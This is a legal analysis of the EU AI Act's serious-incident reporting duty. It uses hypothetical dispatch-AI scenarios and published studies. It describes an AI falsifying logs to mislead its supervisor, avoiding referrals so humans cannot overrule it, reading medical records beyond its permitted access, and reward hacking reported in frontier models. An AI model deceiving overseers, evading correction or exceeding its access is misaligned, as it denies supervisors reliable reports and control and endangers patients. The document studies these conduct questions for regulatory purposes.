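The case for including near misses rests mainly on the early warning aim in paragraph 2 of the draft guidance, where the Commission mentions "important risks" as well as harmful patterns. A risk may not have caused harm yet. An authority could also learn as much from the fault in the dispatch system if the caller recovers as if the caller dies, because the fault is the same.

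Because near misses are excluded, a fault can recur many times before it must be reported to the authority. If one false log entry in 200 leads to a listed harm, independently of the others, it would take 200 false entries on average to produce the first reportable event. The probability that the first 100 cause no listed harm is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. If near misses counted, the first false entry that anyone discovered would be reportable.

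However, a narrower duty to report only events that caused harm is compatible with the same purpose. A report of one death can give early warning of others, particularly when a provider sells the same system to ambulance services in ten countries. Another aim in paragraph 2 is to let authorities act in good time "when incidents occur". The Commission adds in paragraph 25 that the focus on serious incidents filters out reports that need no action from authorities. That paragraph is about fundamental rights, but the concern applies at least as much to near misses, which are likely to far outnumber harms.

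EU courts give purpose more weight than courts in many countries do. The Court of Justice looks at a provision's wording, its context and the aims of the law it belongs to, and has sometimes gone well beyond the wording. The best-known example is *Sturgeon* (2009), on air passengers' rights. The regulation expressly grants fixed compensation for cancelled flights but not for delays. The Court extended this compensation to passengers who arrive three or more hours late. It reasoned that they lose time like passengers on cancelled flights, that the regulation aims to protect both groups, and that the regulation mentions long delays in connection with compensation in one of its recitals.

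The same argument does not support the broad reading here, because two of its steps fail. The delayed passengers had suffered the same loss as the others, whereas a person who narrowly escapes injury has not suffered what an injured person has. The recital that introduces the reporting duty, Recital 155 of the AI Act, also describes serious incidents as those "leading to" death and the other harms, and does not mention events that might have led to them.

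The Court has also held that an interpretation based on purpose may not deprive clear and precise wording of its effect. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2010), a dispute about VAT refunds for insurers, the Commission argued that lawmakers had left a cross-reference out of a directive by mistake. The Court refused to interpret the directive as if the cross-reference were there. The argument for including near misses is weaker, because lawmakers appear to have left out the words "might have led" deliberately. The words were in a draft and Parliament asked to keep them, but the final text does not include them.

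Legal certainty is another reason not to read near misses into the definition. Companies must be able to tell from the text what the law requires, especially when they can be penalised for getting it wrong. A provider that read Article 3(49) and concluded that a harmless event was not reportable would have a strong defence. The Act's purpose can still help decide what counts as harm in doubtful cases, because terms such as "serious harm" are open to interpretation.

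### Events that look like near misses but count

The draft guidance treats some averted injuries as harms in their own right, which narrows the exclusion. Under paragraph 15, serious harm to health can include medical or surgical intervention to prevent a life-threatening condition or the impairment of a body function. The Commission gives "additional unplanned medical treatment" as an example. If a late ambulance crew has to give a patient emergency treatment that would have been unnecessary half an hour earlier, the provider should report it, even if the patient is well the next day.

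This is a sensible reading, since an operation is a burden on the body even when it succeeds. The Court of Justice took a similar view in a case about compensation, *Boston Scientific* (2015). A manufacturer had found that a component in some of its pacemakers might fail early, and patients had theirs replaced as a precaution. The Court held that a pacemaker from such a series could count as defective without proof that that particular device had the fault. It also held that the replacement operation was a personal injury for which the producer was liable, if the operation was necessary to overcome the defect. The judgment concerned liability rather than reporting, but it shows that "harm" can include what a person undergoes to prevent something worse.

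Under paragraph 15, whether an event counts depends on how people avert the injury. If a supervisor spots the wrong ranking and sends an ambulance in time, the event is a near miss and nobody has to report it. If a surgeon averts the same injury two hours later, the event probably counts. The treatment must also result from the system's error. A caller with appendicitis would have needed an operation anyway, so the event is reportable only if the delay made the operation longer or more complicated.

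Some of the other harms in paragraph 15 can leave no lasting effect. Impairment of a body function can be temporary, and the Commission sets no minimum duration. The list also includes foetal distress, a sign that a baby may not be getting enough oxygen. If an ambulance reaches a woman in labour late and the baby shows signs of distress, that is serious harm under the Commission's list even if the baby is born healthy and most people would call it a lucky escape. It is also serious harm if a person escapes physical injury but develops a psychological illness that prevents normal daily life.

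A near miss for people can still cause actual harm to property. If an AI safety component fails and a goods lift carrying only a grand piano drops two floors, no one is hurt, but the piano is probably beyond use, and that damage is enough for point (d).

A disruption of critical infrastructure can be serious because of its possible consequences, but the disruption itself must have happened. Under paragraph 19, a disruption is serious if, for example, it "might result in an imminent threat to life". Suppose an AI system wrecks the pumps at a waterworks so badly that engineers have to rebuild them, and reserve tanks keep the taps running until then. Nobody falls ill, but the disruption is real and irreversible, and the threat to the water supply may make it serious. If an engineer had blocked the command before it reached the pumps, there would have been no disruption, regardless of what the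 command could have caused.

The Commission also accepts that some reports will turn out to be unnecessary, since paragraph 22 requires a provider to send an initial report within two days even if it is unsure whether the disruption is irreversible. If engineers restore the service on the fifth day, the event was never a serious incident, although the provider was right to report it. This does not extend the duty to near misses in general, because a disruption has already occurred and the provider is unsure only about its extent.

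It would be reasonable to treat injuries the same way. Suppose a patient is still under observation fourteen days after an ambulance delay, and doctors do not yet know whether there is lasting damage. Strictly speaking, the provider is not yet aware of a serious incident and could wait. But it may send an incomplete first report, and the Commission's advice on infrastructure suggests that the Commission would want one here too. Sending the report carries little legal risk, and waiting could cause the provider to miss the deadline.

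### Version 1: false entries and no delay

In version 1, the provider does not have to report harm to health, because the false entries did not affect any caller's treatment. They did not damage property or the environment either. The supervisor lost a means of catching errors, which might have led to a death, but Article 3(49) no longer covers harm that only might have happened. The falsification could still count as a serious incident if it infringes an obligation that protects fundamental rights, because such an infringement can be a listed harm even if nobody is injured.

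An authority might try to use point (b) instead, but it would have to show that the disruption was serious as well as irreversible. A serious disruption is hard to find because the service answered every call on time, even assuming that the dispatch centre is critical infrastructure. The authority would have a better argument on irreversibility. The false entries will probably stay false, because nobody recorded the real reasons for the rankings at the time, and paragraph 21 of the Commission's draft guidance mentions the corruption of "essential records" that nobody can reliably restore as a sign that a disruption is irreversible. Point (b) also covers the "management" of infrastructure, and the supervisor was managing the service on the basis of a false record. The authority's case would be stronger if the system had corrupted years of records that hospitals needed to treat patients.

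The conclusion depends on the auditor being right that there were no delays. The auditor cannot establish this from the falsified log and would need independent evidence, such as telephone records and the ambulances' location data. If that evidence later shows that someone died after a delay, the case becomes version 3.

### Version 2: a late ambulance and a full recovery

Neither a delay nor the danger a caller is in while waiting is a listed harm. If the caller in version 2 felt faint, sat down and was fine by the time the crew arrived, the provider has nothing to report under point (a), even if another caller with the same symptoms might have died.

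The word "recovered" does need some care, because a person can recover only from something. Small changes in the facts can bring the event within the duty:

- The caller lost consciousness during the delay and came round without help. This is probably reportable, since loss of consciousness is a temporary impairment of a body function.
- The caller had a severe allergic reaction that would have lasted five minutes with prompt treatment but lasted forty. The system did not cause the reaction, but it arguably caused the other thirty-five minutes of it, and these may well amount to serious harm.
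- The caller recovered at home but spent the next night in hospital because of the delay. This is reportable if the caller's condition made the stay necessary. A stay purely as a precaution is a closer case.

A provider could object that a few minutes of unconsciousness are not "serious harm" in the ordinary sense, and that the Commission only lists what such harm "can include". This objection is reasonable for very brief episodes, but much less convincing where the caller was in real danger throughout, even if the danger passed by itself.

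In version 2, the ambulance was late but there is no sign that the delay caused or prolonged a serious condition, so on these facts the event is a near miss and falls outside the duty. The provider will rarely know enough to reach that conclusion alone. Dispatch records can show when the ambulance arrived, but only the caller, the crew or a doctor can say what happened to the caller in the meantime.

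## Is deceptive or goal-directed conduct an "incident or malfunctioning" at all?

Deceptive conduct will usually count as an "incident or malfunctioning", and so will most goal-directed conduct. In version 1 of the dispatch example, the false log entries are a fault in the system even though they delayed no call. Fundamental rights aside, version 1 falls outside Article 3(49) only because it lacks the harm the definition requires. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, took a similar view of the OpenAI agents that used a dormant German wiki as a message board, finding none of the four listed harms clearly present.

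### What the two words mean

The Act defines neither "incident" nor "malfunctioning". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compared the Act with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most capable models, and found no general definition of "incident" in any of the three.

The European Commission tries to fill this gap in paragraphs 7 to 12 of its draft guidance. It describes an incident as "a not planned/programmed deviation in the characteristics of performance". A malfunction can mean that one of the system's functions is "not performing as intended", or that the system falls short of the performance the provider stated in the technical documentation. The examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour".

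The Commission is less clear about how "incident" and "malfunctioning" relate. In paragraph 9 it infers from the word "or" that a malfunction is not an incident, whereas medical device law treats malfunctions as one type of incident. In paragraph 11 it then advises against a strict distinction and explains "malfunctioning" as a matter of emphasis. The distinction makes little practical difference, since either one satisfies this part of the definition.

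The difference between "incident" and "malfunctioning" would matter more if "incident" already implied harm. Paragraph 8 gives that reading some support by citing the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm. But if every incident were harmful by definition, most of the phrase "leads to any of the following" would be redundant. Either way, a harmless fault would still be a malfunction.

The word "incident" in Article 3(49) presumably covers more than technical failures, although the word "deviation" suggests another narrow reading that would limit it to technical faults. For safety components, lawmakers wrote "failure or malfunctioning", and they repeated that phrase in Article 6(1b), which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added. In Article 3(49), they wrote "incident" instead of "failure".

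The German version is broader still. Ukrow's legal commentary *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)* (2025) quotes it as "Vorfall oder Fehlfunktion bezüglich eines KI-Systems" (an incident or malfunction *relating to* an AI system). All language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, and the German wording could cover an event that involves the system even if the system was not at fault.

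Some of the Commission's examples of possible serious incidents are also hard to describe as technical faults. In paragraph 62, a lending model uses postcodes as an input and so rejects applicants from mainly minority neighbourhoods. In paragraph 58, a system that decides where to cut power uses a proxy for household income. Someone may have chosen those inputs deliberately, and the software may process them without error.

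### A false log entry

When the dispatch system writes a false log entry, one of its functions is not performing as intended. Paragraph 10 covers "any function", so this failure counts even if the ranking, the system's main function, worked properly.

Article 3(12) supports this, because it defines intended purpose to include the conditions of use that the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider that tells ambulance services to supervise the rankings through the log has made accurate logging part of what it sells.

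The answer is less clear if the provider has stated an error rate. Suppose the provider promises in the technical documentation that at least 97% of log entries are accurate, and an audit of 10,000 entries finds 210 false ones. The system meets its stated performance, with 97.9% accuracy, but each false entry is still a failure to perform as intended. The Commission's list of examples supports counting these entries as malfunctions, because it requires a drop in accuracy to be "significant" but sets no such condition for misclassifications.

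The opposite reading would reward providers for promising less. Counting every error also has a drawback, since almost every AI system makes some. If each one is an incident or a malfunction, this element excludes very little, and whether an event is a serious incident depends almost entirely on the listed harms.

### An unapproved goal pursued by permitted means

Suppose the dispatch system is allowed to refer unclear calls to a human call-taker for review. Call-takers sometimes overrule its rankings, and the system has developed a tendency to avoid being overruled, so it refers fewer calls than it should. It never exceeds its permissions, and all its log entries are true.

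A system can malfunction while acting within its permissions, though the provider might argue otherwise. Permissions determine what a system is able to do, not what it is for. A bookkeeper with authority to sign cheques, for example, may sign them only for certain purposes. The provider built the referral function so that a person would check unclear calls. Some unclear calls no longer reach a person, so the function is not performing as intended.

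The answer is different if the goal has no effect on what the system does. Suppose researchers examine the system's internal workings and find the same tendency, but the system produces exactly the same rankings and referrals as it would without that tendency. In that case, no function has failed, and there is no deviation in performance.

Recital 12 of the Act accepts that an AI system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in some circumstances. The Act's definition of an AI system, as printed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems with "explicit or implicit objectives". Ukrow's comparison of the drafts shows that the 2021 proposal referred to objectives set by humans, a condition the final text omits. An unapproved goal is therefore not in itself a malfunction. The system must also do something that departs from what the provider intended.

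The example "unexpected system behaviour" is better read together with paragraph 8, which requires a deviation in performance. Taken literally, it would also cover a surprising ranking that turns out to be right. Article 3(18) defines performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and a surprising decision that serves the purpose does not reduce that ability.

### Deception that training rewarded

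Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scorer cannot tell a true answer from a false one, training can reward the false one. The dispatch system may have learned in this way to log whatever reason a reviewer would find convincing, whether or not it was the real reason for the ranking.

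OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) explains that models may learn to lie about completing a task because doing so earns a high reward. In one test, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. Its older model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses.

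METR, an independent evaluator, reported related behaviour in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It gave o3 software and AI research tasks with automatic scoring and looked for attempts in which the model pursued a high score without doing the work described. It found 8 such attempts among 1,087 (0.7%) on a broad set of mainly software tasks, and 39 among 128 (30.4%) on a set of AI research tasks where the model could see how the scoring worked.

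Article 73 would not have required a report of either finding, since neither involved a high-risk system in use. But the figures suggest a possible defence. A provider could argue that its system has not deviated from anything "programmed", because training selected for log entries that reviewers accept and the system writes such entries. If the provider had also measured the rate of false entries before release, it could add that the behaviour was not "unexpected".

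This defence applies the wrong standard. Under Articles 3(12) and 3(18), performance is a system's ability to achieve the purpose the provider has stated, and the training reward is only a means to that purpose. Writing log entries that persuade supervisors is not the stated purpose of any dispatch system.

The European Union drew the same distinction in July 2026, when it added Article 5(1a) on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Providers may not market a system whose intended purpose is to generate such images. They also may not market a system that lacks adequate safeguards if its design, training or other features make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. The second rule would be unnecessary if the intended purpose included everything that training foreseeably produced.

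Knowing about a fault in advance does not make it intended. A lift manufacturer may know that one door sensor in 10,000 fails each year, but each failure is still a malfunction.

The defence is stronger if the provider planned the deception, because the words "not planned/programmed" literally exclude it. The other definition in paragraph 10 covers most such cases because it compares the system with its documentation. A similar case outside AI is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software controlled emissions fully only under test conditions. The software did what engineers had programmed it to do, but the cars still did not perform as stated. A provider could avoid a mismatch with its documentation by stating there that its log is unreliable, but it would then struggle to show that the system meets the logging requirements in Article 12.

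### Does the system's intention matter?

Neither Article 3(49) nor the draft guidance requires a finding about what the system intended. To establish a malfunction, an auditor can compare the log with the recorded calls and the rankings. If the system logged "mild symptoms" as the reason for a low ranking when the caller had reported severe chest pain, the auditor has good evidence of a malfunction without knowing why it did so.

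Lawmakers referred to purpose elsewhere in the Act. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", although it is enough that the techniques have the effect of distorting someone's behaviour. California's SB 53 depends more heavily on purpose. As Sidhu and colleagues note, its critical safety incidents include a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring", so anyone applying that wording has to decide what the deception was for.

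Evidence of a model's intention is hard to interpret. When METR asked o3 whether its way of obtaining a high score matched what the user wanted, the model answered no ten times out of ten. This does not show whether o3 recognised the mismatch while working on the task or only when asked. Researchers also disagree about whether such systems have intentions at all. A provider with fifteen days to report cannot settle that question, and would not need to under a test based on performance.

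Such a test treats an ordinary software bug and learned deception alike. If a formatting error attaches the wrong reason to a ranking, the supervisor is as badly informed as if the system had concealed the real reason. Treating them alike is sensible for an early warning system, because the supervisor loses the same safeguard in both cases.

The cause matters once the provider starts to investigate. A formatting error probably affects one type of entry, and a software patch will correct it. A learned tendency to write what reviewers like to read could also appear in other functions, and the provider may have to retrain the model. The cause also affects how many incidents to count, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. Like the 200 small delays in one day, the 210 false entries are best treated as one malfunction if they share a cause.

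### When a user asked for the deception

Suppose a manager at the ambulance service tells the system to record shorter response times to hide delays from a regulator, and the system complies. The system has helped deceive the regulator, but it has done what its user wanted.

Researchers who classify AI incidents often separate malfunction from misuse. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, distinguishes a system's failure to perform from harm that arises when someone uses a working system against another person. Its coders identify misuse by the use that led to the harm, whether or not the system worked. They do not decide whether the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, because that is a legal question.

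The Commission cannot leave it open, because paragraph 10 measures performance under reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as under the intended purpose. A system can therefore malfunction by obeying. Whether it does depends mainly on what the provider said it would do:

| What the user asks for | What the provider has stated | Incident or malfunctioning? |
|---|---|---|
| An invented call log for a staff exercise | The system can write training material | No, it performs as intended |
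| False response times in the real log | Users cannot change the log | Yes, the system falls short of its stated performance |
| False response times in the real log | The log is accurate, with no mention of such requests | Probably, since managers with targets to meet are a foreseeable source of misuse |
| Forged invoices for a manager's private business | The system ranks emergency calls | Not a malfunction, and an incident only on the broadest reading |

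Under the German text, the forged invoices could be an incident "relating to" the system. That would rarely lead to a report, because under paragraph 14 the Commission would not accept a causal link where the harm is due to unexpected use.

A user's request also excuses only the deception the user asked for. If the manager asks for shorter log entries and the system shortens them by leaving out every delay, the manager has not asked it to mislead the regulator. The omission is a fault like any other false entry, and the provider cannot blame the manager for it.

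## Can conduct that injures no one still infringe fundamental-rights obligations?

Conduct that injures no one can still infringe fundamental-rights obligations, because point (c) of Article 3(49) requires a breach of a legal obligation, not an injury. This makes it the widest of the four listed harms. In version 4 of the dispatch example, where the system ranked calls from a mainly minority district low for months, the provider probably has to report even though nobody has proved an injury. In version 1, where false log entries delayed no call, the provider probably does not have to report, but this conclusion is less certain than it is for the other listed harms.

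### An obligation, a purpose and someone in breach

Point (c) covers "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights rarely imposes such obligations on companies directly, because it mainly binds EU institutions, and Member States when they implement EU law. Companies' obligations to protect Charter rights usually come from more specific laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or the directives against discrimination. A directive binds private companies only through the national law that implements it, so point (c) must cover breaches of that national law too. Otherwise it might not cover a private employer whose recruitment system rejected women, which is the kind of case the Commission gives as an example.

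The obligation must also be intended to protect fundamental rights. The GDPR clearly qualifies, since its first article states that aim. Other laws are harder to classify because the Charter also covers property, the freedom to conduct a business and consumer protection. A lawyer could therefore connect almost any EU rule, even one on food labels, to a Charter right.

Finally, someone who owes the obligation must break it. An AI system has no legal duties, so its conduct can lead to an infringement but cannot itself be one. The infringer is a person or an organisation, such as the ambulance service or the provider. Point (c) does not specify who the infringer must be, so a provider may have to report that its own customer has broken the law, despite having an obvious commercial reason not to.

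Many of these obligations can be broken without hurting anyone. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that an infringement of the GDPR does not in itself entitle a person to compensation because damage is a separate condition, which means the GDPR can be infringed without causing damage.

Providers may find it difficult to recognise an infringement in time. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), point (c) can work as a trigger only after someone has mapped all the relevant obligations, determined what infringes each of them, and translated the results into signs that a developer can observe in its own data. A provider has at most fifteen days to report, while a court may take years to decide whether one employer discriminated. Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide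 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The Commission's narrow reading

The European Commission accepts in paragraph 24 of its draft guidance that point (c) lacks the word "serious", but it still wants to read "intended to protect fundamental rights" narrowly because the reporting duty applies only to serious incidents. Paragraph 26 limits reports to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". Examples include a credit scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods or whose names come from a certain region, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

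There is a good case for some threshold. If a recruitment system causes an employer to answer one applicant's data request a day late, the employer has infringed the GDPR, but few people would call that a serious incident. The other three listed harms are all grave, so a reader would expect the fourth to be similarly grave. Industry groups also want a threshold. In *EU: BSA Calls for Smarter, Streamlined AI Incident Oversight* (2025), the Business Software Alliance asked for reports only of genuinely serious harms, including serious infringements of fundamental rights.

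However, the Commission's reasoning does not lead to the threshold it chose. Paragraph 26 sets limits based on how bad an infringement is and how many people it affects. A narrow reading of "intended to protect fundamental rights" would limit only which obligations count. It might leave out food labelling, for example.

Little in the text suggests that an infringement must be large in scale. Recital 155, which *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) quotes in a footnote, does not call the infringements "serious". It uses the plural "infringements", but Article 3(49) uses the singular. Lawmakers created a separate term, "widespread infringement", for breaches that affect many people.

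The drafting history supports the same reading. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include breaches of fundamental-rights obligations in its definition of a serious incident. It required providers to report serious incidents and, separately, any malfunction that constituted such a breach, with no condition that the breach be serious. The Council later moved the breach into the definition's list of harms without adding the word "serious". The move itself arguably changed the meaning, since the breach now falls under the term "serious incident". That is a fair argument for requiring some gravity, but not for requiring a minimum scale.

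The Commission wants to align with the OECD's definitions, which distinguish ordinary AI incidents from serious ones. An ordinary incident includes "a breach of obligations" that protect fundamental rights, whereas a serious one requires "a serious breach". The comparison partly helps the Commission, because the Act's term "serious incident" matches the OECD's serious category, but the wording of point (c) matches the ordinary one.

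A requirement of scale also produces an odd result when only one person is affected. Suppose a biometric system wrongly identifies a man as a wanted criminal and he spends a month in detention. He is not physically hurt, so point (a) does not apply, and an infringement affecting one man is not large in scale. If he had instead broken a leg and spent a night in hospital, the provider would have had to report it. This difference is hard to defend because fundamental rights belong to individuals. A better threshold would be whether the infringement is significant, with the number of people affected counting as one kind of evidence.

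Providers would in any case need to know what "large scale" means. AFME, the banking association, pointed out that paragraph 26 requires a large scale while other parts of the draft seem to include single incidents. It asked for an objective criterion like the 5% figure for property. DORA, the EU law on digital resilience in finance, offers a model. Its thresholds include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*.

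Applied to version 4, those two thresholds lead to different results. Suppose the ambulance service receives 300 calls a day, a fifth of them from the minority district, and the low rankings last 180 days. That makes 60 × 180 = 10,800 affected calls. Their share of all calls, 20%, is twice the first threshold, but their number is only about a tenth of the second. A local service would rarely meet a threshold based on absolute numbers, however badly its system treated people.

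The apparent scale of an infringement also depends on whether the deployer or the provider counts the cases. If 500 employers use the same biased recruitment tool and each receives 40 applications, each employer sees only 40 of the 20,000 cases the tool has handled. AFME noted that it is unclear whether the requirement of scale applies to deployers. If it does, a small employer could almost never identify a serious incident under point (c) from its own records, and the provider might not hear about the problem.

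### Unauthorised access to personal data

Suppose the dispatch system has a login for a hospital database to check which emergency departments are open. To improve its predictions, it starts using the login to read callers' medical records. Nobody set or approved that goal. It reads 4,000 records but doesn't change or share any data.

The hospital may not have infringed the GDPR. The GDPR requires security measures that are appropriate to the risk, and even appropriate measures sometimes fail. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about a cyberattack on the Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice held that unauthorised access by outsiders does not in itself prove that the measures were inadequate, but that the agency had to prove they were adequate. The hospital would also have to prove that its measures were adequate, which would be difficult if a login gave access to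 far more than its purpose required.

The ambulance service has a weaker defence, because the system that read the records was its own. The GDPR requires a legal basis and a specified purpose for using health data, and the service had neither. The service could object that it never decided to read the records, but in *juris* (2024) the Court held that an organisation cannot escape liability simply by blaming someone who acted under its authority. That case concerned people, but it would be strange if an organisation could escape liability more easily by blaming its software than by blaming an employee.

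An infringement is therefore likely, and the system's conduct led to it. Whether the provider must report it depends on the reporting threshold. Reading 4,000 people's medical records without permission significantly interferes with their privacy, and an authority could reasonably consider the scale large. If the system had read one record by mistake, the provider would not have to report it under the Commission's reading, but would under the Act's text alone. A separate duty to notify data protection authorities of breaches may apply in either case.

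Version 1 may also breach the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and organisations to take every reasonable step to correct errors without delay. If an identifiable caller reported chest pain and the log gives "mild symptoms" as the reason for their ranking, the entry is inaccurate personal data about their health. The ambulance service could reply that it took reasonable steps and that the system hid the errors. If it corrected the entries as soon as the audit found them, an infringement is doubtful, and an interference that affected nobody's treatment would hardly be significant. The case for an infringement would be stronger if the service had ignored earlier complaints about the log.

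### Version 4: discrimination behind a false log

In version 4, the relevant obligation comes from the Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers healthcare and applies to the ambulance service through national law. The directive prohibits treating people less favourably because of their ethnic origin. It also prohibits apparently neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

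Neither form of discrimination requires an injury. In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian company that fitted garage doors had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants. The Court of Justice found direct discrimination although no rejected applicant had come forward. *CHEZ* (2015) is even closer to version 4. A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted the meters in a mainly Roma district six or seven metres above the ground, where residents could not read them, while meters elsewhere were at eye level. The Court held that a "particular disadvantage" does not have to be serious or especially significant; a longer wait for an ambulance is a more obvious disadvantage than an unreadable meter.

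A low average ranking does not prove discrimination, because the district may have a higher share of minor complaints, so the provider needs to compare similar calls. If 70% of callers with chest pain in the rest of the city receive the top ranking but only 40% of those in the district do, the difference requires an explanation. Under the directive, such facts can shift the burden of proof to the ambulance service.

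The false log entries prolong the discrimination, because an accurate log would have shown the supervisor that the system ranked callers by where they lived. They also deprive the ambulance service of its defence. In *Danfoss* (1989), which concerned equal pay for women, the Court held that once the figures showed women earning less on average, an employer with a completely opaque pay system had to prove that it did not discriminate. The ambulance service has a similar problem, because it cannot justify rankings whose real reasons nobody recorded.

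Version 4 is therefore very probably a serious incident on either reading. Thousands of calls over several months are large-scale by most standards, and access to emergency care is important enough to make the interference significant. The case also resembles an example in paragraph 59 of the Commission's draft, in which an AI system ranks pipe repairs using a variable that correlates with neighbourhood ethnicity, and so delays access to safe water for disadvantaged groups. The Commission does not ask whether the delay made anyone ill.

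The provider should report once the comparison of similar calls shows a clear disadvantage and the ambulance service has no convincing explanation for it, without waiting for a court to confirm the infringement. A judgment would come years after the fifteen-day deadline, too late for the report to serve as an early warning. The provider can describe the facts without conceding that its customer broke the law.

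### Manipulation that Article 5 bans

The ban on "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" in Article 5(1)(a) is the AI Act's most direct provision on deception. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that it applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

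Because likely harm is enough, a company can infringe the ban before anyone has been harmed. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applicants and talk to them. The system has learned that frightened applicants sign faster, so it falsely tells them that every other lender has refused them. Many sign loans they cannot afford, and the bank discovers the practice before the first payment is due. The bank has probably already infringed the ban. If the infringement also meets the threshold in paragraph 26, point (c) would make the event reportable, although Article 3(49) generally excludes near misses.

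Read literally, the ban in Article 5 could even cover the dispatch log. A false entry impairs the supervisor's ability to make an informed decision, the supervisor leaves a wrong ranking in place, and a caller is likely to be harmed. The ban expressly includes harm to "another person". The main obstacle is the word "purposefully", because it is unclear whether a person must have the purpose or whether a tendency acquired in training is enough. An authority would also hesitate to apply Article 5 because it prohibits the product altogether, while a faulty log normally calls for repair. Article 5 is therefore a weak basis for reporting most deceptive logs.

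### Does defeating human oversight infringe Article 14?

The AI Act is itself Union law, and Article 1 gives the protection of fundamental rights as one of its purposes. This allows an argument that would turn version 1 into a serious incident without any discrimination or misuse of data:

1. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to detect anomalies and override the output.
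2. Under Article 14(2), the aim of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights".
3. Article 16(a) makes the provider responsible for compliance.
4. A system that falsifies its log prevents the supervisor from overseeing it effectively, so the provider has infringed an obligation intended to protect fundamental rights.

The argument is stronger than it may look because it relies on the stated aim of Article 14 itself, not only on the general purpose of the Act. Nothing in point (c) restricts it to obligations in other laws. A system that hides its errors from its supervisor is also exactly what an early warning system should detect.

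The usual objection is that almost every breach of the Act would then be a serious incident, because the Act's rules on data, logs, instructions and accuracy all help to protect fundamental rights. The objection is partly exaggerated, because an incident or malfunction must lead to the infringement, and a missing CE marking or an incomplete technical file does not result from anything the system did. But many breaches do appear in the system's behaviour, and Article 20 already requires the provider of a non-compliant system to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and to inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. If every such breach were also a serious incident, that separate procedure would lose much of its purpose.

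Causation is a greater problem for the argument. Article 14 is about design, so if the provider built a system that could falsify its log unnoticed, it had infringed Article 14 before the system wrote any false entries. A false entry is evidence of the infringement, but under the but-for test the incident did not lead to the infringement, which would have existed anyway.

This reply does not work in every case. Suppose the dispatch system kept accurate records when the company sold it, but a March update to the underlying model caused it to falsify entries. AFME gives a similar example, in which an update to a general-purpose model introduces a new bias into a recruitment system. After the March update, the supervisor could no longer oversee the dispatch system effectively. The malfunction itself arguably puts the provider in breach of its continuing duty to keep the system compliant. The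 provider could still answer that the update, as a change in design, caused both the breach and the false entries.

Even then, not every false entry defeats oversight. Article 14(3) requires measures proportionate to the risks, and an occasional error may be compatible with that. The most important factor is which entries are false. If 210 of 10,000 entries are false and spread at random, the supervisor can still notice most wrong rankings. The case for an infringement is much stronger if the system made 250 wrong rankings and 200 of the false entries each conceal one. The log is still 97.9% accurate, but it hides 80% of the errors that the supervisor is there to find.

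Two features of the Act weigh against the argument more generally. First, under Article 73(7), as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a report under point (c) must be brought to the attention of the national bodies that enforce fundamental-rights obligations, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. These bodies could do little with a notice that a dispatch log was unreliable, which suggests that lawmakers had in mind the laws those bodies enforce. Second, Article 14(2) lists health and safety separately from fundamental rights. In emergency dispatch, oversight mainly protects health, which point (a) already covers. The argument is stronger for a recruitment tool, where oversight is mostly meant to prevent discrimination.

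The Commission's reading would exclude version 1 in any event, because the false entries made a significant interference with callers' rights more likely but did not cause one. Defeating human oversight is probably not a serious incident in itself, though this is least certain where a malfunction disabled oversight that had previously worked. Providers of Annex III systems do not have to settle the question before December 2027, because Article 14 is among the postponed high-risk rules.

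### Where point (c) is the only harm left to report

How point (c) is read matters most for medical devices and for Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties elsewhere, because Article 73(9) and (10) limit their incident reporting under the Act to that point. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) welcomed the draft guidance on this issue as much-needed clarity for businesses worried about reporting the same event twice.

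For a medical device, individual injuries and the pattern behind them can fall under different reporting duties. Suppose an AI device detects 90% of skin cancers in light-skinned patients but only 75% in dark-skinned patients. Among 1,000 patients with cancer in each group, it misses 100 cancers in light-skinned patients and 250 in dark-skinned patients. The manufacturer reports the resulting injuries under device law, individually or in groups. The extra 150 missed cancers may also show that hospitals using the device are discriminating, which is what the manufacturer would report under the AI Act. A narrower reading of point (c) would leave these providers with less to report under Article 73.

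In paragraph 63, the Commission gives another example, in which an insurer's risk tool infers genetic predispositions from pharmacy purchases and raises premiums without the customers' consent. Nobody's health suffers, but the Commission regards the practice as a breach of privacy and equality rights.

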